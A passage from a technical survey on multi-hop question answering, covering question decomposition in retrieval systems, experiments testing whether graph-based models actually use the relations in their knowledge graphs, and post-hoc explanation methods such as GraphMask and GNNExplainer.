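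A sub-question is useless as a search query if it refers to an earlier answer only as "it" or "that university". Lee and Lim (2026) report in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* that ChainRAG, a 2025 system, rewrote such sub-questions afterwards and recovered the missing name 79.3% of the time. Their own system, DER-RAG, tries to avoid the problem by writing all the sub-questions for a comparison at once. For other questions, it waits for each answer and puts the name into the next sub-question.

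*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) requires every sub-question to make sense by itself. "Where does the North Sea meet the Atlantic?" is acceptable, but "Where does that sea meet the Atlantic?" is not. The system adds each sub-question and its answer to a table, and a small separate model decides when the table contains enough to answer the original question. Because the meaning of an entry doesn't depend on the question that led to it, the system can reuse the entry for later questions. In a run of 1,000 questions, it took 23.1% of its sub-answers from earlier questions.

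### When the split goes wrong

Li and colleagues tried DecompRC's method on a question about the chain that bought the French retailer Euromarche in 1991. The question asks how many hypermarkets that chain operated at the end of 2016. The system should have asked which chain bought Euromarche, found Carrefour, and then asked about Carrefour's hypermarkets. Instead it produced:

1. "Which chain that operated how any hypermarkets?"
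2. "In 1991 Euromarche was bought by Euromarche at the end of 2016?"

The method put the points in the wrong places. The copied phrase ran from "a chain" to "hypermarkets", so it included the number to be found and left out the purchase that identifies the chain. That left no request for a number in the second step. "How any" is a typing error in the original question, which the method copied.

Comparison questions can go wrong in the same way. Deng and colleagues give an example in which DecompRC split "Are both Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier from the same country?" into "Are both coldplay?" and "Are pierre bouvier from the same country?" The reading model returned "British rock band" and "Canadian". The system correctly concluded "No", even though the first sub-question is nonsense and neither asks which country anyone is from.

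By an automatic measure, 32.6% of DecompRC's sub-questions were well formed, compared with 68.2% of the meaning-graph method's. But a well-formed sub-question can still be wrong. For a comparison question about Annie Morton, the meaning-graph method generated "What was Annie Moore's age?", which names the wrong person.

Splitting a question can cause errors even when people do it carefully. Min and colleagues gave people hand-marked sub-questions from 50 bridge questions, without the original questions. The participants failed on 15, seven times because of the split. One original question asked which animal races for a national title as part of a college football game. The first sub-question asked only which game, and several games in the paragraphs fitted. The animal race would have identified the right game, but it was in the other sub-question.

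Some multi-hop questions can't be split into sub-questions by copying their words. "What country is the Selun located in?" takes two hops if one paragraph places this mountain in the canton of St. Gallen and another places the canton in Switzerland. But the question doesn't mention a canton, so DecompRC has no words to copy for a sub-question about it.

Language models write better sentences, but they also sometimes split questions badly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that needed more context, then repeated them after failing to get an answer. Kang and Li found similar problems in LogicRAG, a system that plans its sub-questions in advance. When asked for the record label of the guitarist who performed on the *Top Gun* theme, LogicRAG planned to look up the composer's label and never looked for the guitarist. In another case, it searched for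 the city where "the performer" had formed a band before identifying the performer.

### What can bypass the written steps

Min and colleagues suggest giving the reading model the original question as well as the sub-question. That would help with the animal race, but it would also make the written steps less informative. Malon and Bai (2020) describe the extreme case in *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*. Their system reads a question and a passage, then writes a follow-up question for a one-hop reading model. It could simply paste the original question and the passage together as its follow-up question. The reading model would then do the two-hop reasoning without showing the steps. To discourage this, Malon and Bai trained the reading model only on one-hop questions and kept it fixed while they trained the question-writing model.

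In most designs, some information reaches the final answer without passing through the written steps. In every design, the original question influences which sub-questions the system writes. The table shows what else can affect the final answer.

| Design | What the final step receives | What can bypass the written steps |
|---|---|---|
| DecompRC | The original question, candidate answers and their paragraphs | The question and paragraphs, through the scorer. If the unsplit question gives the winning answer, there are no sub-questions at all |
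| RERC | The last sub-answer or, for comparisons, the question and two sub-answers | For comparisons, the wording of the question |
| Meaning-graph splitting | The last sub-answer, or two sub-answers for a fixed operation | Nothing after the split |
| Chain of thought, with or without sub-questions | The original question and all the text so far | The question and anything the model remembers |
| Factored decomposition | The original question and all the sub-questions and answers | The question and the model's memory, but only in the final step |
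| RT-RAG | A question and the answers to the sub-questions below it | New documents, if the system discards those answers and searches for the question directly |
| *Hi-Q* (2026) | The original question, the sub-answers and all retrieved documents | The question, the documents and the model's memory |
| DER-RAG | The sub-answers and retrieved sentences | The sentences and the model's memory |
| DeFT-RAG | The original question and the table of sub-answers | The question and the model's memory. If the system answers directly, the table plays no part |

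DeFT-RAG answers directly from retrieved passages when its first search seems to have found all the necessary information, or when six steps haven't produced enough.

Building a system from separate modules does make the text that passes between them visible. If the first module returns "Columbia" for the Gebbie question, an engineer can replace it with "Flinders University" and run only the remaining steps. DFGN has no equally simple place to make such a correction.

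But a record of a module's inputs and outputs doesn't explain what happened inside. DecompRC's reading model could still reach "1966" by a shortcut, and the written step would be the same. The choice of sub-questions is just as hard to explain, because it comes from BERT's probabilities in DecompRC and from a language model in the newer systems. A language model that can already produce the answer can write sub-questions that lead to it.

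RERC provides two examples of steps that don't explain their results. For a question about Kerry Earnhardt's paternal grandfather, the version of RERC that copies words from the question chose "grandfather" as the relation for both steps. The Reader first returned Dale Earnhardt, who is Kerry's father, and then Dale's father, Ralph. The final answer was right, but the first step is false if read literally. For a question about Alice Claypoole Vanderbilt's mother-in-law, the first relation was only a marker that BERT uses at the start of its input. The Reader still returned her husband, although that relation didn't specify a husband.

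Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe their system's evidence as faithful. They asked seven graduate students to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the system had faithfully shown its reasoning and reached the right answer. The version that produced these two examples averaged 4.22, and the version with fixed labels averaged 4.03. These ratings are better evidence that the reasoning is plausible than that it is faithful.

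## Do graph-based models use the relations in their graphs?

People can understand a fact such as "child, at location, classroom", so they may assume that a model with a graph of such facts reasons from their meaning. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) made this kind of claim in *KagNet*, writing that attention scores make their graph-based model for common-sense questions "transparent and interpretable". Over the next three years, other researchers tested the assumption by deleting graphs, replacing graph networks with much simpler modules, and corrupting the facts in the graphs.

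### Deleting the graph

In 2020, Shao and colleagues rebuilt DFGN with a stronger text encoder, RoBERTa-large. One copy of the encoder selected up to three paragraphs for each HotpotQA question, and a second copy processed them together with the question. Its output then went through an entity graph and fusion blocks, as in DFGN. They later removed the fusion blocks, so the encoder's output went straight to the layers that predict the answer and the supporting sentences.

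They made this comparison both with *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the encoder's weights along with the rest of the model, and with a frozen encoder, where only the layers above it learn. The table gives joint scores, so exact match counts a question as correct only if both the answer and the set of supporting sentences are exactly right.

| Encoder | Exact match with graph | Exact match without graph | F1 with graph | F1 without graph |
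|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 45.91 | 45.98 | 73.93 | 73.78 |
| Frozen | 36.45 | 32.26 | 63.75 | 59.76 |

The graph made no real difference when the encoder was fine-tuned, but it raised the score by about four points when the encoder was frozen. The original DFGN also used a frozen encoder, which may help explain why earlier papers found that their models needed their graphs.

Even those four points may not have come from the graph. The fusion blocks contain trainable layers, so deleting them also leaves a frozen model with fewer trainable parameters. Shao and colleagues replaced the blocks with a two-layer Transformer that had no entity graph. This version reached 36.23 exact match and 63.82 F1, almost exactly the same as the version with the graph.

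They also tested the edges separately. They kept the entities as nodes and compared graph attention, in which an entity receives messages only from its neighbours, with self-attention, in which it receives them from every entity. With the frozen encoder, exact match was 35.79 for graph attention and 35.41 for self-attention.

These results are so close partly because the two mechanisms are nearly the same. Both turn a score into a weight by dividing its exponential by a sum of exponentials. The sum covers only a node's neighbours in graph attention, but every node in self-attention. Setting the score to minus infinity for every pair of nodes that are not neighbours turns self-attention into graph attention, because exp(−∞) is 0. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) likewise describes a Transformer as a graph neural network in which every word is a neighbour of every other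 word.

Suppose Gebbie's node gives a score of 2 to Flinders and 0 to itself, and has no edge to 1966 or Adelaide. Graph attention gives Flinders a weight of 0.88 and Gebbie 0.12. Self-attention also scores 1966 and Adelaide. If it has learned to give each of them −3, the weights are 0.87 for Flinders, 0.12 for Gebbie and 0.006 for each of the others. A low learned score has almost the same effect as a missing edge, so a model with enough training data may not need to be given the edges.

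The edges in these graphs also excluded fewer connections than one might expect, since on average 28.8% of the possible connections were present. Shao and colleagues suggest that this density may be why graph attention had no clear advantage, but the two mechanisms also performed similarly on the sparser graphs.

Some attention patterns inside the pretrained encoder resembled the edges of an entity graph. In one example, "American physicist" and "Czech" had high attention weights to "Emil Wolf". In another, "Sri Lanka" had a high weight to "Julian Bolling" in the previous sentence, even though the sentence containing "Sri Lanka" referred to him only as "He", which has no node in a graph of named entities. These examples were selected, so they show how an encoder could serve the same function as a graph, but not that it usually does.

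The deletion test supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, Min and colleagues found that many HotpotQA questions don't require two hops, so a graph may have had little to add, and a model without one can take shortcuts too. Second, Shao and colleagues compared models trained with and without a graph. Their result means that the graph was unnecessary for accuracy, but a model trained with one could still have relied on it. Testing this requires changing the graph of a trained model, as GraphMask does to identify which edges the model needs.

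In *Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension*, Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2021) raised another objection by presenting S2G, a graph-free model that outperformed all the published graph models on HotpotQA. Earlier graph-free models, including that of Shao and colleagues, had trailed the best graph model, especially at picking supporting sentences. Much of the work on S2G went into choosing paragraphs. The model picks one paragraph, then uses its text to score the others again, because which paragraph is needed second often depends on what is in the first.

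S2G still has some structure. It puts a marker before each sentence and lets the marker exchange information only with the words in that sentence and with other markers. By the reasoning above, this restriction is a small graph. The result is therefore stronger evidence against entity graphs than against building structure into a model in general.

### Replacing the graph network with a counter

DFGN's edges have no labels, so deleting them can't show whether a model would use named relations. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang et al., 2021) studied KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, which do have named relations. All three combine a language model with facts from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of common-sense concepts.

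Wang and colleagues first pruned the models with a method that removes unneeded weights during training. Accuracy did not fall. The layers that process the initial concept vectors lost almost all their weights, although these vectors identify the concept each node stands for, such as "classroom" or "ocean". The layer that encodes relations and node types kept many more of its weights.

They then built a much simpler replacement, the Graph Soft Counter, in which each node and edge holds a single number. For each answer option, it works like this:

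1. A small network looks at each edge's relation and the types of node at its two ends, such as a concept from the question or one from the answer option. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for the edge.
2. Every node starts at 0.
3. Each edge adds the value of the node it comes from to its own number.
4. Each node's new value is the sum of the numbers on its incoming edges.
5. After a second round of steps 3 and 4, the value at the node for the question and option together becomes the graph score.
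6. The system adds this to a score that RoBERTa gives the text, and chooses the option with the highest total.

Only step 1 involves learning. For example, suppose the question mentions "child" and the option is "classroom". The edge from "classroom" to "child" has the number 0.3. The edges from "child" and "classroom" to the question-and-option node have the numbers 0.5 and 0.2. This simplified example leaves out edges in the opposite direction.

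| | "Classroom" | "Child" | Question-and-option node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0.3 | (0.5 + 0.3) + 0.2 = 1.0 |

If ConceptNet had another edge from "classroom" to "child", also worth 0.3, the final score would be 1.3. An option therefore scores highly if many edges of the right types connect it to the question. The counter doesn't receive the concepts that the edges connect, so "child, at location, classroom" and "whale, at location, ocean" would contribute the same amount. It also adds numbers instead of multiplying matrices as MHGRN does, so it can't give a special meaning to one relation followed by another.

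On the same CommonsenseQA test questions, the counter scored 74.48% and QA-GNN scored 73.41%. The counter has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million for QA-GNN. The 1.07-point gap is larger than the spread between training runs, which was 0.41 points for the counter and 0.92 for QA-GNN.

As a control, Wang and colleagues removed message passing. They counted how often each combination of relation and node types occurred and gave the counts to a small two-layer network. This "hard counter" scored 73.62% with one-hop counts and 74.13% with two-hop counts.

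The soft counter was also most accurate when its graph contained only concepts from the question and the answer option. Accuracy fell slightly, to 73.89%, when the graph could include up to 256 concepts, some of which could link the two. So on this dataset, the model did not benefit from anything like a bridge entity.

However, the counter does use relation labels. The values it learned for edges from an answer concept to a question concept include 0.31 for "is" and 0.24 for "has property". In the other direction, the values for the same two relations are 0.07 and 0.06. The counter has learned to give some types of connection more weight as evidence than others, though it can't be reasoning about what a classroom is.

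Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Great Truths are Always Simple*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They reduced each concept vector in the graph half of QA-GNN to a single number, and the graph half still improved in training. Removing a considerable share of the edges significantly reduced its accuracy. On its own, the graph half could answer no more than 60% of CommonsenseQA's development questions, while the language model could answer at least 70%.

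The SAFE system uses paths of up to two hops between question and answer concepts. It deletes the names of the concepts but keeps the sequence of relations and whether each concept belongs to the question, the answer or neither. A small network gives each type of path a score, and SAFE adds up the scores, weighting each by how often that type occurs.

| Graph module used with RoBERTa | Trainable parameters in the module | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
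|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.69% |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11% |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41% |
| SAFE | 4,700 | 74.03% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48% |

SAFE and the soft counter score about the same, although only SAFE preserves the order of the relations. That order therefore doesn't seem to account for much of any benefit these graphs bring on CommonsenseQA.

The simpler modules are also easier to inspect. SAFE uses so few types of path that Jiang and colleagues can list the value of each one in advance. Paths with "causes" or "capable of" have high values, and paths with the vague relation "related to" have low ones. A person could work out SAFE's graph score by hand, which makes it a rare case of a model becoming more readable without losing accuracy. But RoBERTa still contributes most of the accuracy, and its half of the score is no easier to explain.

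### Corrupting the relations

Simple modules can match graph networks, but that doesn't prove the networks were only counting. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested the networks more directly in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained a model with the real ConceptNet, froze it, changed every fact in the graph and tested the model again. If a model reasons from what the facts mean, making them false or absurd should reduce its accuracy.

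They changed the graph in five ways:

- *Relation swapping* exchanges the relations of randomly chosen pairs of edges.
- *Relation replacement* gives an edge the relation that a separate scoring model considers least plausible.
- *Edge rewiring* connects an edge to a concept that was not previously a neighbour.
- *Edge deletion* removes all but ten edges.
- *Learned replacement* uses reinforcement learning to choose new relations. It picks from implausible ones, and its reward is higher when the question-answering model stays accurate.

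The table shows accuracy for MHGRN with a BERT encoder.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Learned replacement | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Relation swapping | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relation replacement | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Edge rewiring | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| Edge deletion | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| A model with no graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |

OpenBookQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science. Learned replacement lowered MHGRN's score there by only 0.3 points, even though the average plausibility of the facts fell from 0.93 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the score by 1.7 points, which left MHGRN with a little over half of its advantage over the model with no graph.

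Learned replacement searches for corruptions that keep accuracy high, so its success proves that some nonsensical graphs work well, not that most do. These figures therefore do not show that the models ignore relations. By contrast, when CommonsenseQA was corrupted with untargeted methods, swapping relations at random removed the whole benefit of the graph, and the other three methods left MHGRN slightly worse than the model with no graph, so MHGRN was clearly using something about the relations.

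More surprisingly, MHGRN hardly needed any edges on OpenBookQA, where it still scored 67.6% with all but ten deleted. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph network's output with zeros, it scored 66.4%, so most of its six-point advantage over the model with no graph did not depend on what the graph contained. Perhaps training with the graph improved the text encoder, but these experiments don't test that. ConceptNet's relations are probably more useful for CommonsenseQA than for OpenBookQA because CommonsenseQA's questions come from ConceptNet.

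The counting results suggest how a model could use relations without using their meaning. The soft counter scores "has property" between two question concepts at 0.73 and "does not desire" at 0.70, so replacing one with the other would barely change the score, even though it would turn a sensible fact into nonsense. MHGRN is a different model, and nobody has shown that learned replacement relies on near-equivalences of this kind. But any network can use a relation as a signal without encoding what the relation means to a reader.

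This matters because MHGRN outputs its highest-weighted path as an explanation of its reasoning. Raman and colleagues sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and took the top path for each answer option. Three people judged whether each path made sense ("readability") and whether it was relevant to the question and option ("usability"). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Paths from | Readability, CommonsenseQA | Usability, CommonsenseQA | Readability, OpenBookQA | Usability, OpenBookQA |
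|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Graph after learned replacement | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

One question asked what type of cards James chose when he decided not to print them. The path from the original graph linked "handwritten" to "print" as its antonym, which is a sensible reason for the answer. The corrupted path linked the same two concepts by the relation "not desires", which makes no sense. Such clear cases were unusual. Raters found few of the original paths relevant, and on CommonsenseQA they rated the corrupted paths slightly higher than the original ones for usability.

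The sample was small and the raters agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the paths were for wrong options, and these may be harder to make sense of. The ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show whether the paths were faithful. They do suggest that neat examples, such as the path from "child" through "classroom" to "schoolroom", aren't typical of what MHGRN produces.

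A readable graph therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the information in it. Graph networks may still be able to reason over relations, though. The experiments with named relations used multiple-choice questions, so the graph only had to help the model choose among a few options. They didn't test systems that search a large knowledge graph for an answer, where the relation may be the only thing that distinguishes 1966 from Adelaide.

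### Graphs and language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems often give a large language model the same graph in two forms. *G-Retriever* (2024) selects part of a graph and writes it out as a list of nodes and edges. A graph network also turns that part into a *graph token*, a vector that goes into the language model alongside the text. Accuracy fell by 22.51% without the graph network and by 19.19% without the written list, so the model seems to have used both forms.

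In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the graph tokens were almost the same for every question. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and the average between tokens for different inputs was at least 0.985 in every version they tested. The graph network's outputs varied much more, with similarities between 0.42 and 0.69, but the layer that converts them into tokens removed most of the variation.

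Di Francesco and colleagues then kept the trained model fixed and replaced the token with the average token, a token from another question, or tokens from graphs with corrupted entities, edges or relations. None of these replacements changed accuracy by more than two points, the smallest difference they treated as real. Replacing the token with zeros lowered accuracy by at least 59 points, so the language model needed a token, but the token didn't have to contain information about the graph.

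They also trained a version that used a constant vector and never had access to a graph. On WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in a knowledge graph, it scored 71.25%, compared with 70.33% for the full system. This is a fairer control than the one in *G-Retriever*, which removed the conversion layer along with the graph. The results from Shao and colleagues' frozen model also show that deleting a graph module can reduce accuracy because it removes useful trainable parts, even if the graph contributes nothing.

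The written graph mattered far more. Removing it lowered scores by 19 to 51 points across the three datasets, including 29 on WebQSP. Di Francesco and colleagues prevented the tokens from collapsing by training the graph network separately first. Even then, a token sometimes encoded the question or a guess at the answer, and sometimes contained graph information that the language model didn't use. UniGFM-RAG's graph prefixes play a similar role to these tokens, so they would be worth testing in the same way.

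*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar et al., 2025) reports a similar result with questions that can't be answered without a graph. Its benchmark, CLEGR, uses fictional subway maps, so a language model can't rely on memory. One question asks for the shortest path between two stations using only air-conditioned lines. Language models with a graph network did no better on these reasoning questions than those with a trained constant vector. Both also received the map as text, so the result concerns the graph network, not the value of the map.

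Graph networks did help in another experiment by Petkar and colleagues, in which models classified academic papers in Cora, a network of papers linked by citations. A language model with only the text of each paper reached 28.69% accuracy, and one with a graph network reached 86.72%. Other tests outside question answering are less favourable to graph structure. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) found that prompts without structural information usually did better than prompts with it. In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025), mildly scrambling the connections made no significant difference on most datasets, but accuracy on the Roman-Empire dataset fell steadily as the scrambling increased.

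The case for graphs is stronger when they help a system find documents. *SmartRAG* (2026) reports that removing the graph that organises a system's stored information cut the system's F1 on multi-hop questions from 0.55 to 0.42. This also removed the stored information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the relations. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) found that some graph-based methods, including a successor to HippoRAG, did best on HotpotQA, while ordinary search did better on detailed one-hop questions. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) likewise found that graphs gained an advantage as questions became more complex.

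Methods that depended entirely on an extracted knowledge graph did worse in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, partly because only about 65.8% of HotpotQA's answer entities were in the graph. If extraction had missed 1966, reasoning over the relations could not recover it.

Liu and colleagues describe one retrieval experiment that is closer to the corruption tests. The RAPL system finds paths in a knowledge graph and gives them to a language model as text. Replacing those paths with shuffled facts lowered the F1 of two GPT models on CWQ, a set of complex questions about a knowledge graph. The models benefited from having the facts arranged as paths, but this could be because they used the relations to reason or because orderly text is easier to process.

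## Can a graph model's reasoning be recovered after training?

Corrupting a whole graph, as Raman and colleagues did, measures how much a trained model relies on the graph in general. Researchers can also interfere with individual messages on a single question to find out which connections produced the answer. This gives a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method extracts from a trained model.

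### Erasure

*Erasure* can produce an explanation as well as test one. Researchers remove as many edges as possible without changing the model's answer, then treat the remaining edges as the explanation. If a model still answers 1966 to the Gebbie question without the edge from Flinders to Adelaide, it didn't need that edge.

An exhaustive search is impractical on real graphs, which can have thousands of edges. Even in the small Gebbie graph, each of the three edges carries two messages per round, so two rounds give 12 messages and 4,096 combinations to test. Removing one edge at a time takes less computation but can be misleading. If two sentences place Gebbie at Flinders, removing either link alone doesn't change the answer, so both seem irrelevant.

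Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, replaced the search with an optimisation. For each prediction, the method looks for a small subgraph S that maximises:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

MI is mutual information, Y is the model's prediction and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is fixed once the model is trained, so the method in effect searches for the subgraph that makes the model's prediction least uncertain. It multiplies each edge by an adjustable number between 0 and 1 and tunes all the numbers by gradient descent, with a penalty for large subgraphs. It then discards the edges with low numbers.

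Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs in which planted patterns determined the correct labels. It identified those patterns up to 43.0% more accurately than the alternative methods. But this score measures agreement with the rule that generated the labels, and a model could have learned a different rule.

### How GraphMask works

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced GraphMask, which trains a small network to decide which messages a model can do without. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each question, GraphMask works like this:

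1. Run the original model and record its node vectors and messages.
2. For every message in every layer, calculate a gate z from the sender's vector, the receiver's vector and the message itself.
3. Keep the message if z is 1. If z is 0, replace it with a baseline vector b.
4. Run the model again with these replacements and compare the two outputs.

The replacement in step 3 is:

m′(u,v) = z(u,v) × m(u,v) + (1 − z(u,v)) × b

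GraphMask learns one baseline per layer, along with the gates. It replaces messages with this baseline instead of deleting them because graph networks can be very sensitive to how many messages a node receives. If Flinders usually has 20 neighbours, deleting 18 of their messages could disrupt the calculation even if those messages contained nothing useful. With the baseline, Flinders still receives 20 vectors, but 18 of them are identical and carry no information about their senders.

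Training looks for the fewest messages that preserve the output:

minimise the number of gates with z ≠ 0, subject to D(f(G), f(S)) ≤ β

f(G) is the original output, f(S) is the output with the replacements, D measures the difference between them, and β is the tolerance, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues set to 0.03. They add a term λ(D − β) to the count of open gates so that they can solve the problem by gradient descent. The multiplier λ grows while the difference exceeds the tolerance, which increases the penalty for closing useful gates, and shrinks when the difference is below the tolerance, which allows more gates to close.

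The count penalises every gate above zero equally, because even a gate of 0.01 lets through information that a later layer could amplify. Gradient descent can't train a plain on/off switch, so during training each gate is drawn at random from a distribution that can produce exactly 0, exactly 1, or any value in between. In practice the gates end up close to 0 or 1.

GraphMask learns one gating function from many training examples and then applies it to new ones, an approach Schlichtkrull and colleagues call *amortisation*. The function evaluates the message from Flinders to 1966 using only what the model had computed by that point, without access to later layers or the final answer.

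### Hindsight bias

These restrictions guard against *hindsight bias*, which occurs when a method finds a small set of edges that would produce the same answer but isn't the set the model used. Schlichtkrull and colleagues demonstrated this bias with a counting task. Each graph has a central node with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the model must predict whether one colour is more common than another. Their one-layer graph network got every example right, which requires counting all the edges of both colours.

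Suppose a graph has five black edges, three blue and two green, and the question is whether black edges outnumber blue ones. A faithful explanation contains all eight black and blue edges. But a method given the answer "yes" can discard all but one black edge, since one is still more than zero. In a graph where the answer is "no", it can discard every edge, since zero isn't more than zero.

The table compares the edges that each method selected with the edges that matter.

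| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search on each example | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask with gates fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Exhaustive search and GNNExplainer both missed about five-sixths of the edges that matter. GraphMask missed almost three-quarters when its gates were fitted separately to each example, so most of its advantage comes from amortisation. Integrated gradients, which measures how the output changes as an edge is gradually introduced, doesn't search for a small subset and did fairly well. But its scores depended on the number of edges, so no single cut-off worked for every graph.

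Faithfulness is unusually easy to test in this setting because the right explanation is known in advance. Nobody can write down the right explanation for a real question-answering model, so evidence of its faithfulness has to be indirect.

### A real multi-hop model

Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to a model that De Cao, Aziz and Titov built in 2019 for WikiHop, a dataset in which a system reads several documents and picks the entity that best answers a query. The nodes in the model's graph are mentions of entities, and the model passes messages between them for three rounds. Three types of edge join mentions that have the same wording, appear in the same document, or refer to the same thing (such as a name and a pronoun). A fourth type, "complement", joins every pair that has no other edge.

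GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. Randomly removing a quarter of the kept edges lowered accuracy to 55.2%, so the model was relying on these edges. Five training runs with different random seeds kept fairly similar sets of edges (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65).

Accuracy was still 45.2% without any of the kept edges. Each node starts with a representation of the query and the words in the mention, which is apparently enough to choose many of the right answers without evidence from other nodes. The mask therefore explains only what the graph added, which is a fairly small part of the model's accuracy.

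A path of kept edges linked the query to the predicted answer in only 72.1% of cases, although the answer received at least one kept message in 99.7%. The average candidate had such a path in 69.2% of cases, so the model was also sending evidence to candidates it rejected, perhaps to compare them. A diagram showing only the path to the predicted answer would make that path look like the reason for the choice, even though most rejected candidates had one too.

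Many of the paths would also make strange explanations. About 74% began with a complement edge, which records only that two mentions have no other connection. Complement edges made up nearly a third of all the edges GraphMask kept, and it kept them only in the bottom layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the model uses them to gather general context before it follows more specific links.

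GraphMask did correct the earlier conclusion that edges between mentions of the same thing were of little use. Accuracy had barely changed when De Cao and colleagues removed all of these edges, but GraphMask kept some of them. Only 2.3% of those it kept duplicated a same-wording edge, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset, so the model seems to use them mainly when matching words isn't enough.

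To compare GraphMask with other methods, Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed each layer's edges and measured the remaining accuracy. They then calculated what share of each method's total importance score went to that layer.

| Layer | Accuracy without its edges | GraphMask | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 33.1% | 51.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Middle | 41.6% | 28.8% | 11.9% | 33.0% |
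| Top | 52.0% | 19.6% | 83.8% | 55.7% |

Removing the bottom layer's edges lowered performance by 26 points and removing the top layer's edges lowered it by 7, yet both rival methods, GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, ranked the top layer as the most important. GNNExplainer did so because of hindsight bias. It often kept only the top-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer, which are enough to reproduce the answer but don't show how the information got there. Integrated gradients underrates information that has to travel through several layers.

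But the 26-point figure probably overstates the bottom layer's importance. Accuracy without that layer's edges was 33.1%, lower than the 45.2% with no kept edges in any layer, probably because the layer test deleted messages outright, while GraphMask replaces them with baselines. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the deletion itself, a problem the baselines are meant to solve. Even so, the layers' order of importance is hard to reconcile with GNNExplainer's scores.

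A small test outside question answering also supports GraphMask. *PROVEX* (2025) describes a graph network that detects intrusions into computer systems. Removing any one of three edges that GraphMask rated highly lowered the anomaly score by 41% to 78% and cancelled the alert. Removing either of two low-rated edges lowered it by 3% or less.

### Attention and gates as explanations

Many graph networks calculate a weight for each message, and reading these weights is much easier than training GraphMask. But a weight may only adjust the scale of a message. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested this on a model that labels the roles of words in a sentence, such as who did something and to whom, and found that low weights did not identify the unimportant messages. The model multiplies each message by a weight called a gate, which averages 0.16. Dropping the messages with unusually low gates removed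 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1 points. GraphMask removed 96% of the messages from the best version of this model and lowered F1 by less than one point.

Ying and colleagues also object that attention gives an edge the same weight whichever node's prediction is being explained. The edge between Gebbie and Flinders might matter for 1966 and be irrelevant to another node, but its attention weight would be the same for both.

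Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that the problem is the usual calculation, which averages an edge's attention weights over all layers, rather than attention itself. Their method, GATT, follows every route from the edge to the node being explained, multiplies the weights along each route, and adds the products.

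In their example, a two-layer network sends messages from node 40 to node 27. The edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. What arrives in the first layer still has to survive the second, where node 27 gives its own old vector a weight of only 0.25. The edge's score is therefore:

0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475

A simple average would give 0.575. The difference is larger for distant edges, whose messages shrink at every step. GATT also gives an edge a different score for each target node, which answers Ying and colleagues' objection. Shin and colleagues report that GATT is considerably more faithful than averaging and conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable". However, on real datasets they mainly compared GATT with averaged weights and random scores, which are easy to beat. GATT also does not account for what the messages contain or how later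 layers use them.

Training can make attention more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) studied small teams of simulated robots that communicate through a single graph attention layer. They added a penalty that encouraged each robot to concentrate its attention on a few others. With this penalty, plain attention weights gave better explanations than GraphMask or GNNExplainer on all three tasks, and the robots performed almost as well as before. This result may not carry over to a model like DFGN, because a single attention layer and at most five robots leave no long routes to recover.

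### Networks that explain themselves

Some researchers try to avoid post-hoc methods by building the explanation into the network. In a *self-explaining graph network*, an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) tested several such networks and found that they didn't guarantee faithfulness, even though the classifier receives only the selected subgraph. The results also varied widely between datasets.

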